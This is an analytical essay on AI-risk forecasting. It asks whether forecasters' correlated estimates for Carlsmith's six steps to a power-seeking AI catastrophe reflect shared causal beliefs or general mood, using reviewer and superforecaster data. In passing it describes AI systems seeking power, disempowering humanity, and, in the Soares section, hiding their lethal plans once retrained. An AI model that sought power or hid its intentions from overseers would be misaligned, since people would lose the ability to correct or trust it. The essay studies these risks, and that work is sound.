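# Do forecasters' correlated estimates of the steps to AI catastrophe reflect real dependence or general mood?

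## What are step estimates, and what does it mean for them to be correlated?

Researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often describe the danger as a series of steps. Somebody has to be able to build a dangerous system, somebody has to want to build it, attempts to make it safe have to fail, and so on until the catastrophe itself. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. That probability is a step estimate, and the product of all the step estimates is the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence.

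Some people in the field suspect that forecasters who give a high number for one step also give high numbers for all the others. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, traces this suspicion to a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in present efforts to limit it, were also more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. That seemed backwards to Heninger, since people who expect the worst have the most reason to consider other options. He guessed that each expert had a general sense of how bad things were and based their answers to specific questions on it. He wondered whether people who work on AI safety do the same, and listed nine questions on which they might, including how soon human-level AI will arrive, how abruptly it will improve after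 that, how hard it is to teach a machine values, and how hard it is to govern the research.

He admitted that his evidence was thin. He had a vague impression that people's answers were correlated. When he checked three pairs of answers in a survey of machine-learning researchers, he saw no correlation, though he doubted that these were the right people to ask. He also thought that some pairs of answers ought to be correlated. So we need to state the suspicion more precisely before anyone can test it, and the easiest place to start is a worked numerical argument.

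### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the version of the argument for AI catastrophe to which several groups of reviewers have since assigned their own probabilities. He asks whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could still realistically reach. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (scientific research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. "Alignment" means giving such systems objectives that do not lead them to act against their designers' intentions.

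| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
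| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for his estimates differ a good deal from step to step. His Timelines estimate is his own forecast of technical progress, which he does not argue for in the report. He doubts Incentives mainly because collections of narrow, specialised tools might do most of the work that people want done. On Alignment Difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that is safe in every possible circumstance, but he is much less sure that it is hard to build one that merely behaves well in the circumstances it meets. For Disempowerment, he notes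 that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of the whole human species. He says he has not thought very much about the last step.

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He regards this as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

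An analyst could divide the argument into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it with separate claims for a system's awareness of being an AI, for misaligned goals and for power-seeking, and Carlsmith also gives a version with only three steps. The choice of steps can affect how correlated the estimates are. If an analyst splits one claim into two that mean nearly the same thing, almost everyone will give similar answers to both, and that similarity won't be evidence about the forecasters.

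### Why the chain already allows for dependence

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B happens in those cases where A happens. Formally,

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and therefore P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

For more steps the pattern continues:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The rule holds for any events, related or not. Independence is the special case where P(B | A) equals P(B), so learning that A happened gives no reason to revise the probability of B.

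Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose between a bag of red marbles and a bag of white ones, then draws five marbles from the chosen bag. Each marble, taken alone, has a 50% chance of being red. The chance that all five are red is also 50%, because once the first comes out red, the others are certain to be red too. Multiplication gives this answer even though the draws are completely dependent, as long as each probability takes the earlier draws into account (50% × 100% × 100% × 100% × 100%). Multiplying 50% by itself five times gives about 3%, which is wrong because it treats the draws as independent.

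Carlsmith's own figures contain a milder case. In the six-step version, he gives Alignment Difficulty 40%, assuming that strong incentives exist. In the three-step version, which leaves incentives out, he gives the same claim 35%, and explains that without incentives fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. If x is the probability he would give Alignment Difficulty without strong incentives, then 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x = 0.35, and x is 15%. His figures are round, so rounding alone could move that result by more than ten points either way. He therefore treats incentives and alignment difficulty as dependent, and his 40% already includes the effect. Raising his 5% "to allow for correlation" between those two steps would count it twice.

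*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much the conditional probabilities can matter. It discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection: AI may hit a technical ceiling, people may ban the dangerous research, the systems may turn out aligned, or people may manage to detect and disable the ones that are not. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. But Grossi thinks the best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be AI systems themselves, and those tools work only if alignment has worked. He therefore divides oversight equally into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50% to 25%. Changing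 that one input raises the chance of destruction to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%, which is one and a half times the original figure (Grossi calls the increase roughly a third). The even split rests on a principle of indifference that he admits is controversial, so the 9.375% is more an illustration than a forecast.

Forecasters may get the step estimates wrong even if they multiply them correctly. Carlsmith worries that people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less related than they are. For example, a forecaster estimating the Disempowerment step might picture today's governments and laboratories. But the step assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite any earlier warnings. In that world, institutions are probably weaker than ours or the technical problem is harder, so an estimate based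 on the present will tend to be too low.

### Three things called correlation

Events in the world can depend on one another. If AI-based oversight needs aligned AI, a failure of alignment makes oversight more likely to fail, whatever anyone believes. Grossi also describes a case in which a failed attempt to ban research leaves human understanding lagging behind the technology, so the attempt itself makes later oversight harder.

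A single person's beliefs can also depend on each other. Carlsmith, for example, would lower his estimate for the next step if he learned that strong incentives were absent, as the 40% and the 15% show. This kind of dependence concerns how a person would revise their beliefs after learning something new, so it can exist even if the person is wrong about the world.

Cross-forecaster correlation describes how forecasters in a group differ from each other. The correlation between two steps is positive if forecasters who give higher estimates for one tend to give higher estimates for the other. This correlation is not direct evidence about how any of them would respond to news, or about AI.

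If one forecaster, Ana, gives 80% to both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and another, Ben, gives 20% to both, their estimates are perfectly correlated. Yet Ana might still give 80% to Disempowerment if asked to suppose that alignment had been easy and large failures had happened anyway, for instance through carelessness. In that case she sees no link between how hard alignment is and whether disempowerment follows. Conversely, a group of forecasters could all agree with Grossi that oversight depends heavily on alignment, while their estimates for each layer differ only by small, unrelated amounts. Those estimates would show no correlation even though everyone in the group believes the dependence is strong.

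Surveys also don't ask for enough information to show whether a forecaster thinks two steps are connected. That requires both the probability of the later step if the earlier one happens and its probability if the earlier one doesn't, and step estimates give only the first. Carlsmith's 15% could be recovered because he also published a version of his argument with one premise removed, but an equivalent figure can't be recovered from a forecaster's six step estimates alone.

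Psychologists who study political opinion face the same difficulty. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, object to the usual practice of asking many people about their attitudes once and inferring the structure of a belief system from the pooled answers. Such data mix variation within each person with variation between people, and the data alone don't show how much there is of each. Grossmann gives an American example in *How we connect our political beliefs*, where he introduces an interview with Brandt. People who support abortion rights tend to oppose the death penalty, but that doesn't mean a person who changed their mind about one would change it about the other. The relation between people can even have the opposite sign from the relation within a person. Practised typists are both faster and more accurate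 than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

The correlation also depends on who is surveyed. A survey that combined worried safety researchers with sceptics from other fields could show a strong correlation between steps even if neither group showed any on its own, because the safety researchers would give higher estimates for every step. Carlsmith says that he and the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for concern about them. Adding or removing such people changes the correlation without changing the actual risk from AI.

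### Four explanations

Suppose that the correlation across forecasters is real. At least four things could produce it.

Step estimates may move together because forecasters hold different beliefs about a shared driver, an underlying condition that affects several steps. One example is the difficulty of alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard has reason to expect both that dangerous systems will be deployed and that people will struggle to correct them afterwards. If such beliefs explain the correlation, it could be entirely reasonable.

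The halo effect occurs when one overall impression influences judgments of separate attributes, as when a customer who likes a brand also assumes that its products are safe and its managers honest. A forecaster subject to this effect has a general impression that the AI situation is bad, or fine, and leans that way on each question, whether or not the impression is relevant. Heninger means something similar by a general factor of doom, although he thinks the factor feels less like an emotion because the people concerned have detailed arguments.

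Dispositional pessimism is a stable tendency to expect bad outcomes, whatever the subject. A forecaster with this tendency would be gloomier than others about wars, epidemics and elections as well as AI.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach or keep a particular conclusion. A forecaster who wants a high or low final figure may adjust the step estimates until they produce it. A coherence shift can have a similar effect without any such wish, as people's judgments of separate pieces of evidence gradually change to fit the conclusion they are forming.

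These can operate together in one person. A gloomy reader may find the bleaker writing on alignment more convincing, come to believe that alignment is very hard, and after some years of working on the problem have reasons to keep believing it. Carlsmith reports that his own central estimate ranges between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", on which considerations are salient, and so on. The effect of mood suggests a passing impression, since a stable disposition would not vary in this way, but the salient considerations could equally be beliefs about a driver. He does not say whether his estimates for all six steps change or only one or two.

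Response style, a person's habits in using the answer scale, can look like pessimism even though it isn't a view about the future. Every premise in Carlsmith's list points towards disaster, so a person who favours high numbers ends up with a high overall probability and a person who avoids them ends up with a low one, even if the two would agree in conversation. Carlsmith mentions a general reluctance to give very high probabilities. This has a large effect over many steps, since a forecaster who never goes above 90% cannot reach more than about 53% after six. A preference for extreme numbers makes a mild leaning look strong on every question, so people who differ only slightly look like two camps.

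Rewording the premises to say that things will go well should reveal whether a forecaster simply favors high numbers, because such a forecaster will then seem optimistic. Carlsmith wrote a version like this, and his answers were the exact complements of his originals: 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. But he had set out to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Detecting a habit of favoring high numbers would require forecasters who had each seen only one of the two wordings.

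## How closely do individual forecasters' estimates move together?

To test Heninger's suspicion, we need people who have all estimated the same steps. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review a draft of his report and give their own probability for each of his six steps. Twelve agreed to make their reviews public. Their answers, in per cent, are below, next to Carlsmith's. Reviewers gave their own overall figures, which do not always equal the product of their probabilities for the steps.

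| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
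| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anon 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anon 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

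Any calculation of the correlations has to leave out Soares and Anon 2. Soares gave his 95% for Alignment Difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and then a single 95% for the later steps together. Anon 2 gave no number for Alignment Difficulty. That leaves Carlsmith and ten reviewers, who each gave numbers for all of the first five steps. Including Soares would have raised the correlations, because he is high on everything. Including Anon 2 would have lowered them, because Anon 2 is nearly certain of Timelines but almost rules out Disempowerment.

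### What the correlations are

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of estimates rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The average coefficient over the ten pairs of steps is 0.26. The highest is 0.81, between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, followed by 0.63 between Incentives and High-Impact Failures. But Timelines correlates negatively with both Incentives (−0.42) and High-Impact Failures (−0.36), so reviewers who thought dangerous systems were more likely to be feasible by 2070 tended to give lower estimates for those two steps.

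With eleven people, a correlation coefficient must exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only the top two pairs meet this threshold, and the second would fail after a correction for comparing ten pairs.

The groups are small, so it is worth calculating the figures in several ways. Ranks replace each estimate with its position in the group, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, so the gap between 0.1% and 1% counts for much more than the gap between 50% and 51%. That suits a chain of multiplied probabilities, where lowering one step from 1% to 0.1% cuts the result by a factor of ten. The last three columns use plain percentages and leave out first the most optimistic reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, then the most pessimistic, Daniel Kokotajlo, then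 both.

| Pair of steps | Percentages | Ranks | Log-odds | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines, Incentives | −0.42 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.54 | −0.55 |
| Timelines, Alignment Difficulty | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Timelines, High-Impact Failures | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.44 |
| Timelines, Disempowerment | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
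| Incentives, Alignment Difficulty | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.60 | −0.34 | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| Incentives, High-Impact Failures | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Incentives, Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Alignment Difficulty, Disempowerment | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
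| High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The correlation between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment persists in every column, although its true size could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. Nearly all the other correlations depend on who is in the sample. Thorstad gives 20% to Incentives and 0.1% to Alignment Difficulty, far below everyone else on both, and leaving him out changes the correlation between those steps from 0.29 to −0.34. Timelines and Alignment Difficulty correlate at 0.84 among the other ten forecasters, but including him weakens this correlation because he gives 75% to Timelines despite his very low estimate for Alignment Difficulty.

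The average of the ten coefficients, 0.26, measures a general outlook better than any single pair does. If the answers were unrelated, the average would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.26 is rather more than chance would normally produce. Without Thorstad the average is 0.15, which chance could easily produce, and without both Thorstad and Kokotajlo it is almost zero.

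Removing the reviewers at both ends of the range is a harsh test, because if a general outlook exists, we'd expect to see it most clearly in them. Leaving out some other reviewers raises the average, to 0.33 without David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and to 0.39 without Anon 1, a software engineer on an AI research team. So the data are compatible with a moderate general tendency, and also with one strong link plus a couple of unusual people.

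The sixth step, Catastrophe, adds little evidence. Ten people have an estimate for it, and its correlations with the other five steps run from −0.18 (Incentives) to 0.59 (Timelines). None is large enough to rule out chance in a group of ten. Thorstad thinks permanent disempowerment is extremely unlikely, but he gives a 98% chance that it would be a catastrophe if it happened.

### People who are high on one step and low on the next

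Wallace gives Timelines only 10%, the lowest figure in the group, and High-Impact Failures 95%, the highest. He is doubtful partly because he suspects people will need to understand the goals of such systems to build them at all. He puts Alignment Difficulty at 30%, and although his overall estimate is only 2%, he expects serious trouble if the systems arrive and alignment proves hard.

Anon 1's estimates fit the theory of general gloom even less well, with 90% on Timelines, 80% on Alignment Difficulty, 10% on High-Impact Failures and 90% on Disempowerment. Anon 1 gave the low figure because they were confident that smaller accidents would alert people in time. The 90% on Disempowerment assumes that the large failures have happened, so it is consistent with the 10%. By then the early warnings have failed, and someone who was relying on them has little reason left for hope. If that is how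 Anon 1 reasoned, their optimism about High-Impact Failures led to their pessimism about Disempowerment.

We can also compare each forecaster with the group's median estimates, which are 65%, 80%, 50%, 65% and 50% for the first five steps. Kokotajlo is the only one of the eleven above the median on all five, and nobody is below it on all five. Five people (Levinstein, Nanda, Thorstad, Wallace and Anon 1) are above it on at least one step and below it on another. The other five are never on both sides, but each gave at least one answer exactly on the median, and such answers are common.

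One reason may be that the reviewers had read Carlsmith's numbers before giving theirs. Four of them give exactly his 80% for Incentives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner matches him on three of the six steps. If they were copying him, their estimates cluster around his, and the correlation depends on the few who moved away. We therefore can't use these figures to work out what ten people would have said independently.

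### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accuracy on short-term questions. Ten of them had expertise in AI. All 21 first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their estimates one last time in May 2023. The table gives the median estimates in per cent.

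| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |

In both rounds, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps (that somebody will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find them hard to align). They gave lower probabilities to the last three, which concern whether the systems would then do great damage and whether people could stop them. Their final median for the whole chain was 1%, compared with his 5%. If people differed mainly in how pessimistic they were about AI, the superforecasters, as the less worried group, should have been lower on every step. Discussion widened the differences,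 as their medians rose on the first three steps and fell on the last three, although the change in membership may account for some of that.

We can't tell from the medians whether the same forecasters gave the high answers across steps, but the individual estimates from the first round are also public. Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every step. The correlations between their estimates for different steps, calculated on the raw percentages, are as follows.

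| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | −0.14 | | | | |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.09 | 0.28 | | | |
| High-Impact Failures | 0.22 | −0.35 | −0.10 | | |
| Disempowerment | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.02 | |
| Catastrophe | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With twenty people the threshold is about 0.44, and no pair reaches it on log-odds. The average correlation over the ten pairs that match the reviewers' is −0.01, or −0.04 on ranks. (Log-odds are undefined for answers of 0% or 100%, which several superforecasters gave.) Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, which were closely correlated among the reviewers, correlate at only 0.17. The correlation between Incentives and High-Impact Failures changes from positive to negative. On ranks it is −0.45, just past the threshold, but one borderline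 result among ten pairs is weak evidence.

These correlations are less precise than two decimal places suggest. The true correlation between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment could plausibly be as high as 0.57 among people like these, which overlaps with the range for the reviewers. Chance is less likely to explain the average, because a general tendency as strong as the reviewers' 0.26 would probably have shown up in a group of twenty.

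Some individual answers are startling. One AI expert gave 100% to Alignment Difficulty and 0.001% to High-Impact Failures. Another gave only 9% to Timelines but 50% to Disempowerment. A non-expert gave 100% to both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, but 20% to Disempowerment.

Answers this scattered may mean that forecasters had independent views about each step, or that they were answering slightly different questions. There is good evidence for the second explanation. One expert gave two sets of forecasts because the answers depended on what Carlsmith meant by a system's "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for the public table. Another gave 5% to Disempowerment, 6% to Catastrophe and 5% to the entire chain, which makes sense only if those step estimates did not assume the earlier steps. In 2023, the superforecasters as a group gave 80% to the Timelines step but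 only 40% to artificial general intelligence existing by the same year, 2070. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ, so the answers could both be right, but he is unsure that the difference justifies so large a gap. He also considers the Catastrophe step substantially an ethical question, so a low number there may reflect a moral view about a world run by machines more than a hopeful forecast.

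Random differences in how people read a question usually weaken correlations, so the superforecasters' real opinions could be more strongly correlated than their estimates. The same problem affects the reviewers' estimates, though perhaps less, since several reviewers had worked on AI risk and knew the vocabulary. Carlsmith's table marks Anon 2's very low estimate for Catastrophe as a possible misreading.

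### A larger, less careful survey

For *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates collected estimates from 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they took the invention of AI as given and added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic. Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant, which Bates lists among the survey's faults.

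Fourteen respondents called themselves experts, at least marginally. When asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, they gave an average of 39.1%, against 23.2% for the whole sample. But their estimates for most of the steps were close to the whole sample's. They were slightly lower on incentives (95.1% against 97.2%), slightly higher on alignment (75.6% against 72.8%), and almost identical on exposure to situations where the system could do great damage. The groups differed much more on disempowerment, where the experts averaged 75.9% and the whole sample 57.0%. Bates attributes almost all of the difference between the groups to that step.

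Individual respondents' answers did move together somewhat. Readers objected that the essay treated each person's estimates as unrelated. Bates replied that there was more correlation than chance would produce, more of it positive than negative, and that most of it involved the alignment question. Multiplying each respondent's own six estimates and averaging the results gives about 17%. Drawing each of the six from a randomly chosen respondent, thousands of times, gives an average of just under 10%. Random drawing keeps the same set of answers to each question and removes only the connection between one person's answers, so the two averages should be close if that connection did not matter. Missing answers account for part of the gap. A handful of people who gave high estimates throughout also have a large effect on the averages, so the comparison does not show that the typical respondent's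 estimates were consistently high or low.

The reviewers and these readers are far from random samples of people with opinions about AI. A survey advertised on sites devoted to the subject will attract some very worried people alongside milder readers, and that mixture could account for the correlation. The superforecasters came to the subject through a general talent for forecasting, and theirs is the only sample with no overall pattern. Selection is an obvious possible explanation for the contrast, but the three groups differ in so many other ways that it would be rash to settle on it.

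"Pessimistic about one, pessimistic about all" is therefore too strong as a description of forecasters in general. It does fit some reviewers, namely Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Soares, who gave high estimates for nearly every step they were willing to estimate. They also have the three highest overall probabilities, and a high overall probability almost requires high estimates throughout, because a single low one brings the product down. Reaching 30% over six steps takes a geometric mean of about 82% per step, and reaching 65% takes about 93%. Someone who judges the field by its most pessimistic members will therefore see pessimism about every step, even if the estimates are uncorrelated among forecasters as a whole. Optimists can reach the same total for different reasons. Wallace gets to 2% mostly by doubting that the systems will exist by 2070, while Anon 1 gets there by expecting them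 soon and trusting people to heed the warnings.

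## Can shared beliefs about causes explain the pattern?

If two forecasters disagree about a cause that affects several steps, one can give higher probabilities than the other for all of those steps, even if they agree completely about how one event leads to another.

### One driver behind two steps

Suppose that a condition H, such as alignment being very hard, affects two steps, A and B. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if H holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Once we know whether H holds, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B. Two forecasters, Clara and Dan, accept all of this and differ only in how likely they think H is. Clara thinks it is 80% likely, and Dan thinks it is 20% likely.

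Dan's probability for A is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. To estimate B, he has to suppose that A has happened, which is evidence for H because A is four times as likely with H as without it. His probability for H therefore rises from 20% to 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%. His estimate for B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 50%. The table gives the same calculation for Clara and extends it to a third step, C, which depends on H in the same way.

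| | Dan | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in H at the start | 20% | 80% |
| Estimate for A | 32% | 68% |
| Credence in H if A happens | 50% | 94% |
| Estimate for B, given A | 50% | 76% |
| Probability of both A and B | 16% | 52% |
| Credence in H if A and B happen | 80% | 98% |
| Estimate for C, given A and B | 68% | 79% |

Clara's estimate is higher than Dan's for every step, and her probability for A and B together is more than three times his, though neither has reasoned badly. In a survey of people who differed only in their credence in H, whoever gave the highest estimate for A would also give the highest for every other step.

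But a difference in mood could produce the same four numbers for A and B. Suppose that neither of them has ever thought about H, and that Clara would agree with Dan's 32% for A and 50% for B if she were more cheerful. Her gloom multiplies every chance of a good outcome by 8/17. The chance that A doesn't happen falls from 68% to 32%, and the chance that B doesn't follow falls from 50% to about 24%. That leaves her with 68% for A and 76% for B. Nobody could tell from the step estimates alone whether her numbers came from a view about H or from her mood. Asking both of them to assume that H is true would help to distinguish the two.

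In the model, Clara and Dan also disagree less with each step. Each step that happens makes H look more likely, and this changes Dan's mind more than Clara's, so they are 36 percentage points apart on A, 26 on B and 11 on C. If a single driver explained why Carlsmith's reviewers disagree, and if they all took the earlier steps into account, their estimates should also get closer together along the chain. But the eleven complete sets of estimates don't get closer overall. The standard deviation is 25 percentage points for Timelines, 22 for Incentives, 27 for Alignment Difficulty, 27 for High-Impact Failures and 30 for Disempowerment. So either more than one thing divides the reviewers, or they have trouble imagining that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith feared, or both.

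Some beliefs about causes should push estimates in opposite directions. Suppose H now makes A more likely but B less likely, so that B has a 20% chance if H holds and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Dan still gives 32% and 50%, but Clara gives 68% to A and only 24% to B. Beliefs about early accidents could work this way. A forecaster who expects AI systems to misbehave often while they are still fairly weak might think a trillion dollars of damage quite likely but a permanent loss of control unlikely, because people would become alarmed in time to prevent it. If forecasters reason from beliefs about causes, we should therefore expect a mixture of positive, negative and negligible correlations, depending on which beliefs they disagree about. The eleven reviewers' estimates do show such a mixture, but in a group that small it could also arise by chance.

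### The reasons the reviewers gave

Carlsmith collected his reviewers' comments and probability estimates in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). Several of the comments mention factors that would affect more than one step.

Five of the twelve public reviewers mention warning shots, meaning AI failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Kokotajlo thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on them, and he sees many ways that suitable ones might not happen. Without them, large failures are more likely to surprise people, who are also less likely to have prepared a way to regain control. His doubt about warning shots therefore gives him a reason to estimate high probabilities for both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Neel Nanda wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate premise, which would have made this shared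 cause explicit.

Wallace bases his estimates on a link between understanding an AI's goals and being able to build it. He also doubts that people will teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the systems will take longer to arrive, but alignment will be easier once they do. This fits his low estimates for Timelines and Alignment Difficulty. It gives no reason to expect little damage if the systems arrive and alignment proves hard, and his estimate for that step is the highest of anyone's. A general optimist would presumably have given a lower estimate there too.

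However, forecasters' stated reasons aren't enough to infer their estimates. Anon 1 raises nearly the same possibility as Wallace, that people may need better control over how an AI makes decisions before they can make it more capable. Yet Anon 1 gives high estimates for both Timelines and Alignment Difficulty. Two people can mention the same driver but give it very different weight, and forecasters rarely say in their comments how much weight they give it.

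Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, gives the fullest account of a shared cause. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he repeatedly points to society's incompetence. He imagines a laboratory that catches its system drawing up plans to kill everyone. The staff retrain it until the plans stop appearing, then go ahead over the protests of colleagues who warn that retraining has only hidden the behaviour. In a world like that, alignment could fail without being extraordinarily hard, as long as it was too hard for people to finish between the first sufficiently capable system being built and somebody deploying one.

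The same view of society shapes his estimate of what happens afterwards. He describes the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and bets that the world will still fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He asks why governments that can't stop a handful of academics would stop an industry with enormous amounts of money to gain. His low opinion of society therefore gives him a reason to assign high probabilities both to alignment failing and to people failing to recover. The reviewers' estimates for those two steps were also the most strongly correlated.

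In his replies, Carlsmith agrees that Soares is probably more pessimistic about the world's competence than he is. But he points out that some kinds of incompetence reduce the danger. People are suspicious of strange new technologies such as cloning, and they react very strongly to small accidents, as they did with nuclear power. He also thinks that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps to threats of war against countries that kept building. Soares agrees that such an attack might change minds, but doubts it will happen, because a system that could do that much harm could probably defeat humanity outright. They therefore disagree about both the direction and the strength of the effect that incompetence has on the risk.

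Soares also gives a general reason to expect drivers like this. He says that if the first one or two events on a list come true, some underlying force probably connects the whole list, and the later events should become much more likely. He isn't sure he allows for this enough. Besides the three-step figures in the table of reviewers, he gave rough probabilities for all six steps (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%). They multiply to about 69%, less than the 77% he got from three steps, and he takes the difference as a sign that his later estimates are too low. Adding his six numbers to the other eleven sets raises the average correlation between the first five steps from 0.26 to 0.36.

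Carlsmith gives a less tidy explanation for why his estimates are so far from Soares's. He says he puts more weight than Soares on comparatively hopeful possibilities for many variables, including the ease of alignment, timelines, how suddenly AI improves, society's competence, people's ability to correct mistakes, and the chance that the whole discussion is confused about something important. As a result, he gives a real chance of "no" to many premises that Soares puts above 90%, and these differences compound. But he doesn't explain why one person's views on all these variables should lean the same way. They might have a common cause that neither man identified, or each man's estimates might simply reflect his overall sense of how things will turn out.

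### Eight weeks of argument

If beliefs about causes explain the disagreement, people who argue for long enough should be able to find those beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

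They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, a movement that aims to do the most good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

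Their views barely converged. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited news from outside the project, namely the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

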